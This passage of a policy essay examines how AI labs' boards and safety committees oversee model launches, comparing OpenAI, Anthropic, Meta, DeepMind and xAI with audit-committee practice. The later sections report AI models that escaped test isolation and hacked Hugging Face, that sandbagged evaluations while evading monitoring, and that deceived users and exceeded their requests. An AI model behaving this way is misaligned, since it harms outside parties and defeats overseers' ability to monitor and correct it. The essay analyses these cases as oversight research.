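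Without its own staff, the committee depends on what company employees tell it. The chair's right to information covers what the company's directors receive, so it doesn't help him if managers keep a bad result from the directors, as Boeing's managers allegedly did with safety problems. The committee can talk to the safety teams directly, but those teams change. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The head of safety systems also announced his departure that month. A committee that had relied on him would have needed to find another contact quickly.

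### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic relies more on who chooses its directors than on a committee that reviews launches. In 2023, the company described its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a body of five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who can appoint and remove a share of the board. That share was due to grow to a majority over time.

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to deploy a model. Before deploying one, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the trust. The directors therefore got the facts before a launch, which is more than many audit committees get, but the policy didn't require their consent. Anthropic released a new version of the policy in February 2026.

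The power to remove directors is poorly suited to stopping the release of a particular model. Trustees who objected five days before a launch would have to replace enough directors to change the board's position, and the new board would then have to overrule the chief executive. The threat of removal may still have an effect earlier, because a chief executive who expects to be overruled has a reason to avoid the dispute.

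The trust's 2023 design also allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so new investors with no particular commitment to its mission may eventually help decide whether the trust keeps its powers. The number of votes they hold at that point will matter about as much as who the trustees are.

### Labs with a controlling owner

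At Meta, one shareholder can outvote all the others. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a notice to shareholders, describes how the company approved a new charter that October. Entities belonging to Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, held 56.1 percent of the votes, and their written consent was the only shareholder approval the change needed. Meta held no meeting and asked no other shareholders to vote.

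The new charter creates a class of nonvoting shares, which Meta can use to raise money or pay employees without diluting anyone's voting power. Zuckerberg can therefore keep control as the company grows. A special committee of independent directors reviewed the plan and unanimously recommended it. Meta can evidently form an independent committee when it wants one, but because this one agreed with Zuckerberg, we can't tell whether such a committee could refuse something he wanted.

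Independence rules are based on the assumption that a director who opposes the chief executive can turn to shareholders for support. At Meta, the chief executive controls most of the shareholder votes, so a director who blocked a model he wanted to release would keep her seat only as long as he let her. This would be true even if she had no job, fees or friendships connected to the company. Meta's 2025 safety framework left launch decisions to a leadership team and described no board committee with release authority.

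Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which can replace the people who run it. In its February 2025 framework, DeepMind assigned plans for dangerous models to internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. Their members are employees, so the nearest thing to an independent check is Alphabet's board. That board also oversees Alphabet's other businesses, including search and advertising, and Alphabet's founders hold shares with extra votes.

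SpaceX owns xAI, and Elon Musk runs SpaceX. xAI's 2025 framework made named employees responsible for particular risks but did not provide for a board committee that could stop a launch. As at Meta, adding such a committee would achieve little unless the controlling owner also agreed not to remove its members for using that power.

### What the framework scores measure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published safety policies of 12 AI companies. It scored each policy from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher scored the policies on governance, and two others then checked those scores for consistency.

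Anthropic scored 49 percent on governance, OpenAI 35, xAI 16, Meta 15 and Google DeepMind 12. The median was 20 percent. A company that adopted the best provision for each criterion from among the 12 companies would have scored 75 percent, so most of them could improve a great deal by copying provisions that already exist.

Board oversight is only one of six parts of the governance score, alongside decision-making, internal challenge, audit, risk culture and transparency, so the totals aren't a ranking of safety committees. Anthropic earned 75 percent for having an executive in charge of risk, a role that OpenAI's policy didn't describe. This may be why Anthropic had the higher total even though OpenAI's board committee had more explicit power over launches. The bank research offers some support for giving credit for a strong risk officer, but an officer who reports to the chief executive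 doesn't replace a committee that can overrule the chief executive.

The scores also measure only whether a company has made a promise, not how strong the promise is or whether the company keeps it. A company could earn credit for a committee that meets once a year and never reads a test report. Another could have a demanding committee but score badly because it published only two sentences about it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, citing xAI, which committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without the usual report on its tests. They also disclose that their organization, SaferAI, helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came second on governance with 38 percent.

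Some companies weakened their promises when they revised them. xAI's draft policy set specific limits on dangerous abilities, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's limits on cyberattack skills. Without an explanation from xAI, nobody outside the company can tell whether it dropped the limits because they were badly chosen or because they were inconvenient.

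The 2025 scores are partly out of date because they predate Anthropic's policy of February 2026. They also omit the powers that OpenAI's committee received from the attorneys general, because Stelling and colleagues graded only the frameworks themselves. Regrading OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as it stood in September 2026 would have missed those powers too.

### Designs for a stronger committee

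Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, has worked on two designs that address gaps in these arrangements. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), which he wrote with Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, lists five choices a company has to make: what the board is responsible for, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and what resources it gets.

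OpenAI has made most of these choices in some detail, and its weak point is resources. Anthropic's trust has a separate legal structure and members without a financial stake, but its role is to choose directors, so it makes no binding decisions about models. A company could combine the two approaches by letting an outside trust appoint the members of a safety committee that approves launches. The controlling owner of a company like Meta could do this too, but he would have to give up some control that he couldn't easily take back.

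In *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett proposes that AI developers set up an internal audit team to check whether their risk management works. The team would be independent of senior management and could take complaints from whistleblowers. It would catch gaps like Boeing's missing record of the door plug, and give a committee like OpenAI's a source of information that executives don't control. Seven of the 12 companies in Stelling and colleagues' study scored zero for internal audit.

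Schuett acknowledges that internal audit costs money, slows work down and has little empirical evidence behind it. It also depends on finding auditors who are able and willing to spot bad practices. An accountant can check that a team ran every test on a list, but judging whether the list was any good requires the expertise to write one. Few people have that expertise, and many of them already work for the labs.

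The table compares the five labs. The entries on safety committees and launch decisions for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI come from those labs' 2025 policies.

| | Independence | Expertise | Information access | Release authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Committee of outside directors, two of them not on the company's board; one of the others has commercial ties | Two members are AI safety researchers | Briefings, and the chair attends company board meetings; no known staff | Can halt a release; exact terms not public |
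| Anthropic | Trustees with no financial stake choose some directors | No board safety committee described | Board and trust see the evidence before a launch | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet controls it; internal councils consist of employees | No board safety committee described | What Alphabet's directors see before a launch is not public | Internal councils review plans for dangerous models; no board veto described |
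| Meta | Zuckerberg controls 56.1 percent of the votes | No board safety committee described | Not public | Leadership team decides |
| xAI | SpaceX owns it | No board safety committee described | Not public | Not public |

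## What happened when AI launches were in question

Most of the public record on how directors handle doubtful launches concerns OpenAI, because Elon Musk sued the company. Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, accused it of abandoning its charitable mission. Current and former directors testified under oath at the trial, *Musk v. Altman*, in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. For later events, the record is company statements and press reports, which are weaker evidence because nobody has cross-examined the people behind them.

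### The board that fired Altman

Before OpenAI had a safety committee, new models were reviewed by the Deployment Safety Board, a joint group with Microsoft that was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before this group had evaluated it. Campbell didn't consider the model a huge risk, but she thought the company needed to get used to following its safety process before the models became more powerful.

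Microsoft made that decision, and Altman apparently didn't tell OpenAI's directors about it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports this and also that in winter 2022 he told the board the joint group had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the group had approved only one. If this is right, the directors had the same problem as Enron's audit committee, whose first list of deals omitted two of the ten. They could not see the underlying reviews, so they depended on someone else's summary. But Hagey relied on insiders' accounts, which are weaker evidence than testimony.

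The trial also covered GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had decided a new model didn't need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, as she understood it, she said no. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer accused Altman of releasing GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely telling others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer, who based his opinion on facts he had been asked to assume. Murati's testimony is about what Altman told an executive, so it doesn't establish what the directors heard about the model.

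In November 2023 the board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Tasha McCauley, a director who voted to remove him, testified that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what he said. According to TechCrunch, he had not told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT. The firing coincided with an offer to buy employees' shares. Employees began to side with Altman, Microsoft worked to bring him back, and within days the board reversed its decision. McCauley and Toner resigned.

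Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was not trying to deceive the board (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The jury sided with him and OpenAI (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026), and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict doesn't settle what the directors knew, because the jury was deciding Musk's claims about the charity.

The firing was also not over a particular launch. Toner said in December 2023 that it was about a lack of trust and not about AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). The firing is still relevant to safety committees because the directors used their strongest power and it didn't work. California Insider reports that Altman, in a podcast discussed at the trial, said the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a kind of governance failure. He clarified in court that the outgoing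 board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed a new board.

The directors had formal authority over Altman, but employees and Microsoft had much of the real authority because OpenAI could do little without them. An audit committee that distrusts a finance chief can take the less drastic step of asking an external auditor, whose opinion the company needs. OpenAI's directors had nobody in that position. The resignations resemble the departures of independent audit committee members that Carcello and Neal found after companies dismissed their auditors.

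Executives had wanted to change the board before the firing. WIRED's *'I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me'* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that he had supported removing Toner, without specifying a reason. He had also supported removing Adam D'Angelo, or at least keeping him out of some decisions, after D'Angelo's company launched a chatbot that competed with ChatGPT. The objection to D'Angelo was reasonable, since he had a real conflict of interest. But an executive could use a reasonable objection to remove a director who was a nuisance for other reasons, and outsiders would find it hard to tell. D'Angelo stayed on the board and later joined the safety committee.

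### Two formal delays

Zico Kolter, who chairs the present committee, gave the best evidence so far that it has used its power. He testified on May 12, 2026 that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also delayed models many other times by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that it had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain quotes the trial transcript, and Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live, reported the same words about the two formal requests.

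In the quoted testimony, Kolter didn't name the models or say how long the delays lasted. The reasons could vary widely, since he said in a November 2025 interview, reported in Fortune (2025), that the committee considers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only existential dangers. Either of the two requests could have been for a two-week delay to a chatbot that gives bad advice to distressed users or a three-month delay to a model that could help someone build a weapon.

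Delays caused by requests for data may be more informative than formal delays, because they suggest what happens when the committee hasn't decided in time. If a request for data delayed a model, someone must have held the launch until the committee was satisfied, so the default in those cases seems to have been to wait. The committee also withheld approval until the company produced the evidence, which is roughly what Aghion and Tirole's footnote recommends.

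A formal request is also a stronger step than the conversational suggestions that Compernolle and Richard found among French directors.

The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers accept the committee's authority, or that the committee asked only for delays that managers didn't much mind or had already decided they needed. It would be just as hard to judge an audit committee's power from the fact that it had never argued with the finance chief. Kolter also had a reason to present his committee well, as most committee chairs do in interviews, and evidence of an active committee helped OpenAI's case. However, he was under oath, and his claim about two formal requests is specific enough to check against the committee's minutes.

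### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, and the models were supposed to be isolated from the internet. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 AI agents (separate running copies of the models) found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

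The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Not For Private Gain, which relied largely on OpenAI's own reports.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | An internal team sees some of this |
| June 27 | Staff link suspicious activity to the tests but advise that stopping them is not required | Staff handling the problem |
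| July 4–5 | Agents' activity crashes an internal service | Security team, whose leaders don't know the significance of the May warning |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests after repairs | Security and testing staff |
| July 10–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack | Nobody has yet linked it to OpenAI |
| July 19–20 | An OpenAI security alert leads to an investigation, which finds the link | Security team |
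| July 21 | OpenAI announces its involvement | Safety committee, by this date at the latest |

On July 21, almost two months after the first warning, OpenAI (2026) said that the committee was overseeing a review of the incident and receiving regular briefings from the company on new security controls. Not For Private Gain could not determine whether OpenAI had told the committee about the earlier problems or whether the committee had any part in the decisions that led to the attack.

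The committee probably didn't get the May warning through normal channels, because the warning's significance had not reached the leaders who handled the July 5 outage. A member could still have heard about it by talking directly to the team that saw it, but only if the team recognized that it was important or the member asked the right question. An anonymous hotline would have been little use for the same reason. Unlike Boeing's board, OpenAI's committee had a formal reporting channel, but the information seems to have stopped well below the people who would have used that channel.

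Release authority also could not have prevented the incident. OpenAI said the most capable model involved was an internal research prototype it never intended to release, so there was no launch to stop. The committee has a broader duty to oversee safety and security practices, and its members could have asked how OpenAI contained models during tests, but a committee that concentrates on launch decisions may not think to ask.

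Another problem with having the committee oversee the review is that its own conduct needs reviewing too. Herbert Winokur, an Enron director, stepped back from part of that company's inquiry for the same reason. OpenAI brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behavior, but their work did not include finding out what the directors had known.

After the incident, OpenAI paused training for two weeks on models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI now expects staff who get one of the most severe alerts about a model to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good rule, since someone who is unsure no longer has to justify stopping. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who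 can stop a run or approve restarting it, but did not say whether the committee could do either.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was preparing its next frontier model, GPT-6 Astra, at the same time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, announced that the model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. This meant that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards, and now believed they were sufficient. It began the release two days later, starting with a limited set of organizations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

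It isn't clear who approved the release. OpenAI wrote that "we believe" the safeguards were sufficient, but didn't mention the safety committee. The committee probably reviewed the model, since Kolter had described a final review as part of the process. But there is no public record of when it did so, what it saw or whether anyone objected.

If the committee did review Astra, it had no standard agreed in advance. OpenAI's safety policy did not specify safeguards for Critical models, but said the company would add them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not done so when it rated Astra Critical, and described the company's safeguards as improvised. OpenAI was therefore deciding how much protection was enough while preparing to release the model, so a director who wanted to object could not point to an agreed requirement that the model had failed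 to meet.

The test results were also hard to interpret. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the forbidden hacking requests in one set of tests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another set, OpenAI gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never tried.

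But OpenAI also found that it had become harder to detect misbehavior by reading Astra's written reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, though mostly when it had been told to evade monitoring. This makes the good scores less reassuring, because a model might be able to hide what it can do. Like the generalists in McDaniel and colleagues' experiment, a generalist on the safety committee might have concentrated on the prominent Critical rating and overlooked the finding about monitoring.

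On September 28 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published simulations in which Astra carried out unauthorized attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). The model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently elsewhere. But in OpenAI's own earlier simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra had received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. Both results may be right, since they come from different tests. A committee that saw only OpenAI's result would have had no reason to ask about the difference.

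The US government had also reviewed the model before its release and, according to Brockman, suggested no changes. But The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) points out that this review was voluntary and, by its express terms, did not amount to clearance. The committee therefore had no equivalent of an external auditor's opinion to rely on.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

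On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. That expected improvement may be related to the problems Jain described, because a model that works alone for longer has more opportunities to exceed its instructions.

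Management probably made this decision. OpenAI's own researchers found the problem, and the employee who explained it to the press did not credit the committee in the remarks that Ray and Jackson report. Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" to contrast the company with governments, not managers with directors. The committee may have insisted on the delay in private, or managers may have asked its opinion first. Paul Christiano, who favors much more caution, had joined the committee earlier that month, but there is no evidence that he influenced the decision.

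The delay had a commercial cost. It came the day before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson anticipates claims that OpenAI was only trying to make its technology sound impressive, but notes that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. OpenAI deserves credit for this decision. The case also resembles the evidence from banks, which tended to take less risk when their risk officers had high standing. Jain's team could apparently get bad news to people who were willing to act on it.

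None of this shows whether the committee could have stopped the launch if management had wanted to go ahead. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the committee has this power in practice. Suppose also that managers withhold 30 percent of models with worrying test results, whether the committee is strong or weak. Hearing that managers withheld a model should leave the outsider's estimate at 50 percent, because they were equally likely to withhold it under a strong committee or a weak one.

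A strong committee might make managers more cautious, since they gain little by proposing a launch that the directors will reject. If managers facing a strong committee withheld 40 percent of such models instead of 30, the outsider's estimate should rise to about 57 percent, which is a small change for such a prominent event. The outsider would learn far more if managers wanted to launch a model and the committee stopped them, because a powerless committee could not have done that.

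Kolter's two formal requests are the only known events that might fit this description. He testified in May, so the requests can't include either of the Astra delays. They fit if managers would have launched the models involved on time without the committee, but his statement that nobody pushed back doesn't show whether they would have.

### Delays at other labs

Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares OpenAI's phased release of Astra to that decision. Limiting who can use a model is easier for a company to accept than stopping the launch, because the company can still sell access to some customers. Anthropic's restriction is also weak evidence about its board. If the company's 2025 policy still applied to Mythos, management made the decision, though directors or trustees could have argued for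 it.

A delay at Google DeepMind or Meta would be even harder to attribute to directors, since neither lab's 2025 policy described a board committee that could refuse a launch. An employee might persuade managers to wait, but the public would probably see only a later launch date, or no date at all. Much of what is known about OpenAI's directors came out because a lawsuit forced people to testify, so the lack of similar stories about other labs is poor evidence of how many disputes their directors have had, if any.

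## How outsiders could check an AI safety committee

Outsiders can't count on a lawsuit to reveal whether a safety committee could stop a launch, and they would prefer to know before anything goes wrong. A company can publish some of the evidence itself. Publishing the rest would reveal dangerous AI abilities or private conversations, so an inspector has to examine it in confidence and publish only the conclusions.

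### What listed companies must disclose

The American rules on audit committees are a good starting point for the public part. Regulation S-K is the SEC's list of what public companies must tell investors, and Item 407 of it covers boards and their committees. Companies usually publish this information in the proxy statement. Among other things, a listed company must:

- name its independent directors and describe the kinds of relationships the board considered before calling them independent
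- state who recommended each new candidate for the board, such as the chief executive, another director or a search firm
- report how often the audit committee met, and name any director who missed more than a quarter of their board and committee meetings
- state whether the audit committee has a financial expert and, if it does, name one
- publish the committee's short yearly report, which includes its recommendation about the accounts

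Audit committee disclosures are most useful to investors when they reveal a problem, such as a committee with no financial expert or a member who keeps missing meetings. A disclosure that shows no problems is much weaker evidence, because almost every large company can produce one. Enron, for example, could have named an accounting professor as its financial expert.

Researchers have used company filings to find things the companies probably didn't mean to reveal. Cassell and colleagues, for example, linked misstatements to audit committee members who joined after the chief executive. But a company doesn't have to report what the committee asked, how its members voted or whether management changed a number because of the committee. The SEC's rule also dictates most of what the committee's report must cover, so companies' reports read much alike. In 2015 the SEC asked the public whether committees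 should explain more about how they oversee the auditor, but it never changed the rule.

Meta and Alphabet must follow Item 407, and so must Anthropic now that it has listed its shares. The rule's detailed requirements cover only the audit, pay and nominating committees. A listed AI developer must describe in general terms how its board oversees risk, and the requirement on missed meetings applies to every committee. But the developer doesn't have to report how often a safety committee met, or whether anyone on it can judge a safety evaluation. It could easily publish the same facts about its safety committee as about its audit committee without waiting for the SEC to require it.

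### Evidence for each condition

The table separates what a company could publish from what an inspector would have to check.

| | A company can publish | An inspector has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Members' jobs, investments and pay; who proposed them; who can remove them, and why | Friendships, private promises and threats |
| Expertise | The evaluations and security work each member has done | Whether members notice a flaw in a test report |
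| Information access | The committee's staff and budget; the time between the last test result and the decision | Whether warnings in the company's records reached the committee |

To help outsiders judge independence, a list of ties should cover money going in both directions between members and the company, because the fee ban for audit committees would probably miss a tie like D'Angelo's. How much a fee affects a member's independence depends on the member's other income. A fee of $300,000 is a minor benefit to a retired bank president but could be most of an academic's income. The company can publish the fee, but members may reasonably refuse to publish their personal finances, so an inspector would have to review those.

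Removal rights are probably the most useful item in this row, because they are written down and an outsider can check them without guessing how members feel about the chief executive. The outsider would look for who could remove a member the week after she refused a launch, and whether they would have to give a reason. An old friend of the chief executive whom only an outside trust can remove, and only for misconduct, is freer to oppose him than a stranger he can replace within days.

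Outsiders should also watch who leaves. A listed company has four business days to report a director's resignation. If she resigned over a disagreement about how the company operates, and its executives know this, the company must describe the disagreement and publish any letter she wrote about it. A director who wants to avoid a fight can instead say that she has too many other commitments.

*More than solely reactive*, the study of audit committee departures mentioned earlier, concerns directors who leave before a misstatement becomes public (*Journal of Business Finance and Accounting*). In *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?*, Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2017) studied independent directors more generally. They found that after one left unexpectedly, the company was more likely to restate its earnings, face a shareholder lawsuit and perform badly. They used directors'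 deaths to test whether losing a director causes such trouble, and the evidence fit better with directors leaving because they saw trouble coming.

One director's departure is still only weak evidence of a hidden problem. Suppose 5 percent of companies are hiding a serious problem. In a given year, an independent director leaves unexpectedly at 30 percent of those companies and at 10 percent of the others. A departure then raises the chance of a hidden problem from 5 percent to about 14 percent. That is enough to justify calling the director, but she may have signed a confidentiality agreement. A safety committee's rules should let departing members speak freely to an inspector or a regulator, regardless of any agreement they have signed.

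**Expertise.** A company can publish what each committee member has done, such as designing an evaluation, breaking through a model's safeguards or investigating an incident. This is more informative than a job title. The company could also name the member it considers its expert on safety evaluations and explain why, as it already does for accounting.

An inspector could also give the members an old test report with a known flaw. For example, the testers might have given the model ten minutes for tasks that need an hour. The inspector could probably tell which members know how to read a report by whether they ask about the time limit or only about the conclusion. Members would do a little better than usual, because people read more carefully when they know they're being tested. But the exercise would still identify a committee on which nobody could find the flaw.

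**Information access.** A company can state how many people work for the committee, who hires them, and whether they can open the raw test results without permission. It can also publish the number of days between the last required test result and the release decision, though executives could easily lengthen that period artificially by removing a slow test from the required list. The number of meetings with safety researchers is as ambiguous as the number of audit committee meetings, though a count of zero would be informative.

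The best check is to trace warnings from the people who raised them to the committee. An inspector picks 20 warnings at random from the company's testing records, looks for each one in the committee's papers, and notes when it arrived and whether anyone had softened it. If one warning in five never reaches the committee, a sample of 20 has about a 99 percent chance of including at least one of the missing warnings. If only one in 50 goes missing, the chance is about a third. Finding all 20 is therefore strong evidence that the committee isn't missing a large share of warnings, but it doesn't rule out occasional suppression.

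This method also misses warnings that nobody recorded, or recorded only in an email. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before its models broke into Hugging Face. The newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing. No annual disclosure would include such emails, so an inspector needs the right to search company email and interview the people who sent them. A lawsuit, such as the one OpenAI faces over the incident, can also force a company to produce emails, but it comes after the harm.

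### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, agreeing to a form of outside inspection. "Super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the document is two pages long, including one for signatures, and creates no new regulatory requirements.

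The accord's text, most of which appears in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), sets out four layers of "controls and audits":

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and after release. It also makes sure they don't break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
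3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

This closely resembles the structure around an audit committee, with internal audit, an external auditor and a committee that hears from both. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, whose 2025 policies described no board committee for safety, the fourth layer could be a big change. But none of the layers includes release authority, so a committee might receive every report and make sure the company fixed every problem only after the model had gone on sale.

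The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with administration officials on December 3. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will form its internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027. Each company also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review whether the company is keeping to the accord.

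The wording about the committee is weaker than the wording about the auditor. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A committee that meets in late January may therefore have no audit findings to discuss, and may be reviewing compliance with standards that the company finished writing that week. This isn't a reason to dismiss the first meeting, which has to happen sometime, but outsiders shouldn't treat it as evidence that anyone has checked a model.

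By February 2027, outsiders should be able to ask each company who its auditor is, who chose the auditor and what the auditor may examine. They should also be able to ask who sits on the safety committee, which is the easiest question to answer, and whether the members met the auditor without managers in the room.

Nobody can force the companies to answer, because the accord has no enforcement mechanism, as Duball notes. Trump described it as "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. He told reporters that it is very hard for outsiders to get into these models because they are so complex. He is right, and that difficulty is the main reason to want a skilled inspector. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law.

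### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The company chooses and pays its external auditors, which gives them a reason to withhold criticism. An auditor who reports that the safety committee is powerless may lose the contract, and one known for such reports may not get another. Arthur Andersen had the same incentive when it audited Enron.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not specify who is qualified to be an assessor, what makes one independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. For example, a firm might evaluate safety controls that it helped a company design. Two companies could both keep their promise even if one commissioned a thorough review and the other a superficial one. An assessor might also agree to examine only a narrow set of risks, and customers might take its favorable report as approval of the whole system.

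Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of the assessors' work. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so such rules would probably bring her business. Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. Both would benefit from keeping out cheap competitors, but the problem they describe is real. If a buyer wants only a certificate, a firm that spends six months on the evidence can't compete on price with one that spends a week.

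One reply to the objection is that auditors have a reputation to protect. Andersen stopped auditing public companies within a year of Enron's bankruptcy, and other accounting firms noticed. This reply is weaker for AI because AI auditors have fewer clients. A large accounting firm has thousands, so losing one matters much less than a scandal that could drive away the rest. An AI auditor may have only six possible clients for this kind of work, and it could lose a sixth of its business by upsetting one of them.

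Another option is to let the safety committee hire the auditor, as an audit committee does. This helps when the auditor's job is to check management, but not when outsiders want the auditor to check the committee itself, because a committee that does whatever the chief executive wants can hire an auditor who will praise it. For that check, someone else has to appoint the auditor. For OpenAI, the attorneys general who negotiated the committee's powers would be natural candidates.

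Auditors can become more accurate when the companies they check no longer choose and pay them, especially if someone also checks the auditors' work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each factory hired its own auditor, and auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditor by lot, paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

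The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. Repeat measurements probably mattered too, and chimney smoke is easier to remeasure than a board's independence. Part of the scheme would still carry over. The six companies could pay into a common fund, and a body they don't control could assign an auditor to each and send a second team to repeat a sample of the checks. There are so few qualified auditors that assigning them at random might give the most dangerous model a weak one, so the body might need to choose by skill instead.

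Public disclosure would also make it harder to punish an honest auditor. When a listed company changes its external auditor, it has to announce the change within four business days and disclose any serious disagreements the two had in the previous two years. The departing auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. An AI company could adopt the same rule for the auditor of its safety controls, and could publish what it pays the firm for audits and for other work. The rule would take little work to follow, and a version that also covered individual partners might have brought Andersen's removal of Carl Bass to the directors' attention.

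The test that matters, as Desai describes it, comes when an assessor finds something the developer would rather not hear. An outsider could ask the auditor for one example of reporting an unwelcome finding and keeping the contract. If an auditor has worked for a lab for three years and can't give an example, either the lab is unusually well run or the auditor has a conflict of interest.

### What California and European law add

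Unlike the White House accord, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is binding. Since January 2026, developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have had to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks that covers their internal governance. When they release a new frontier model, they have to summarize their assessments of those risks and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require a safety committee or an external auditor.

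SB 53 can make a voluntary promise enforceable. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to comply with this law. A sentence in it such as "no frontier model launches until the safety committee approves it" would give California's attorney general grounds to act if the company launched one without approval. A sentence stating that the committee "oversees" launches would be almost impossible to violate. Outsiders can therefore learn something from whether a company writes "approves" or "oversees", and they can see when the wording changes, because the company must publish and justify any important revision within 30 days.

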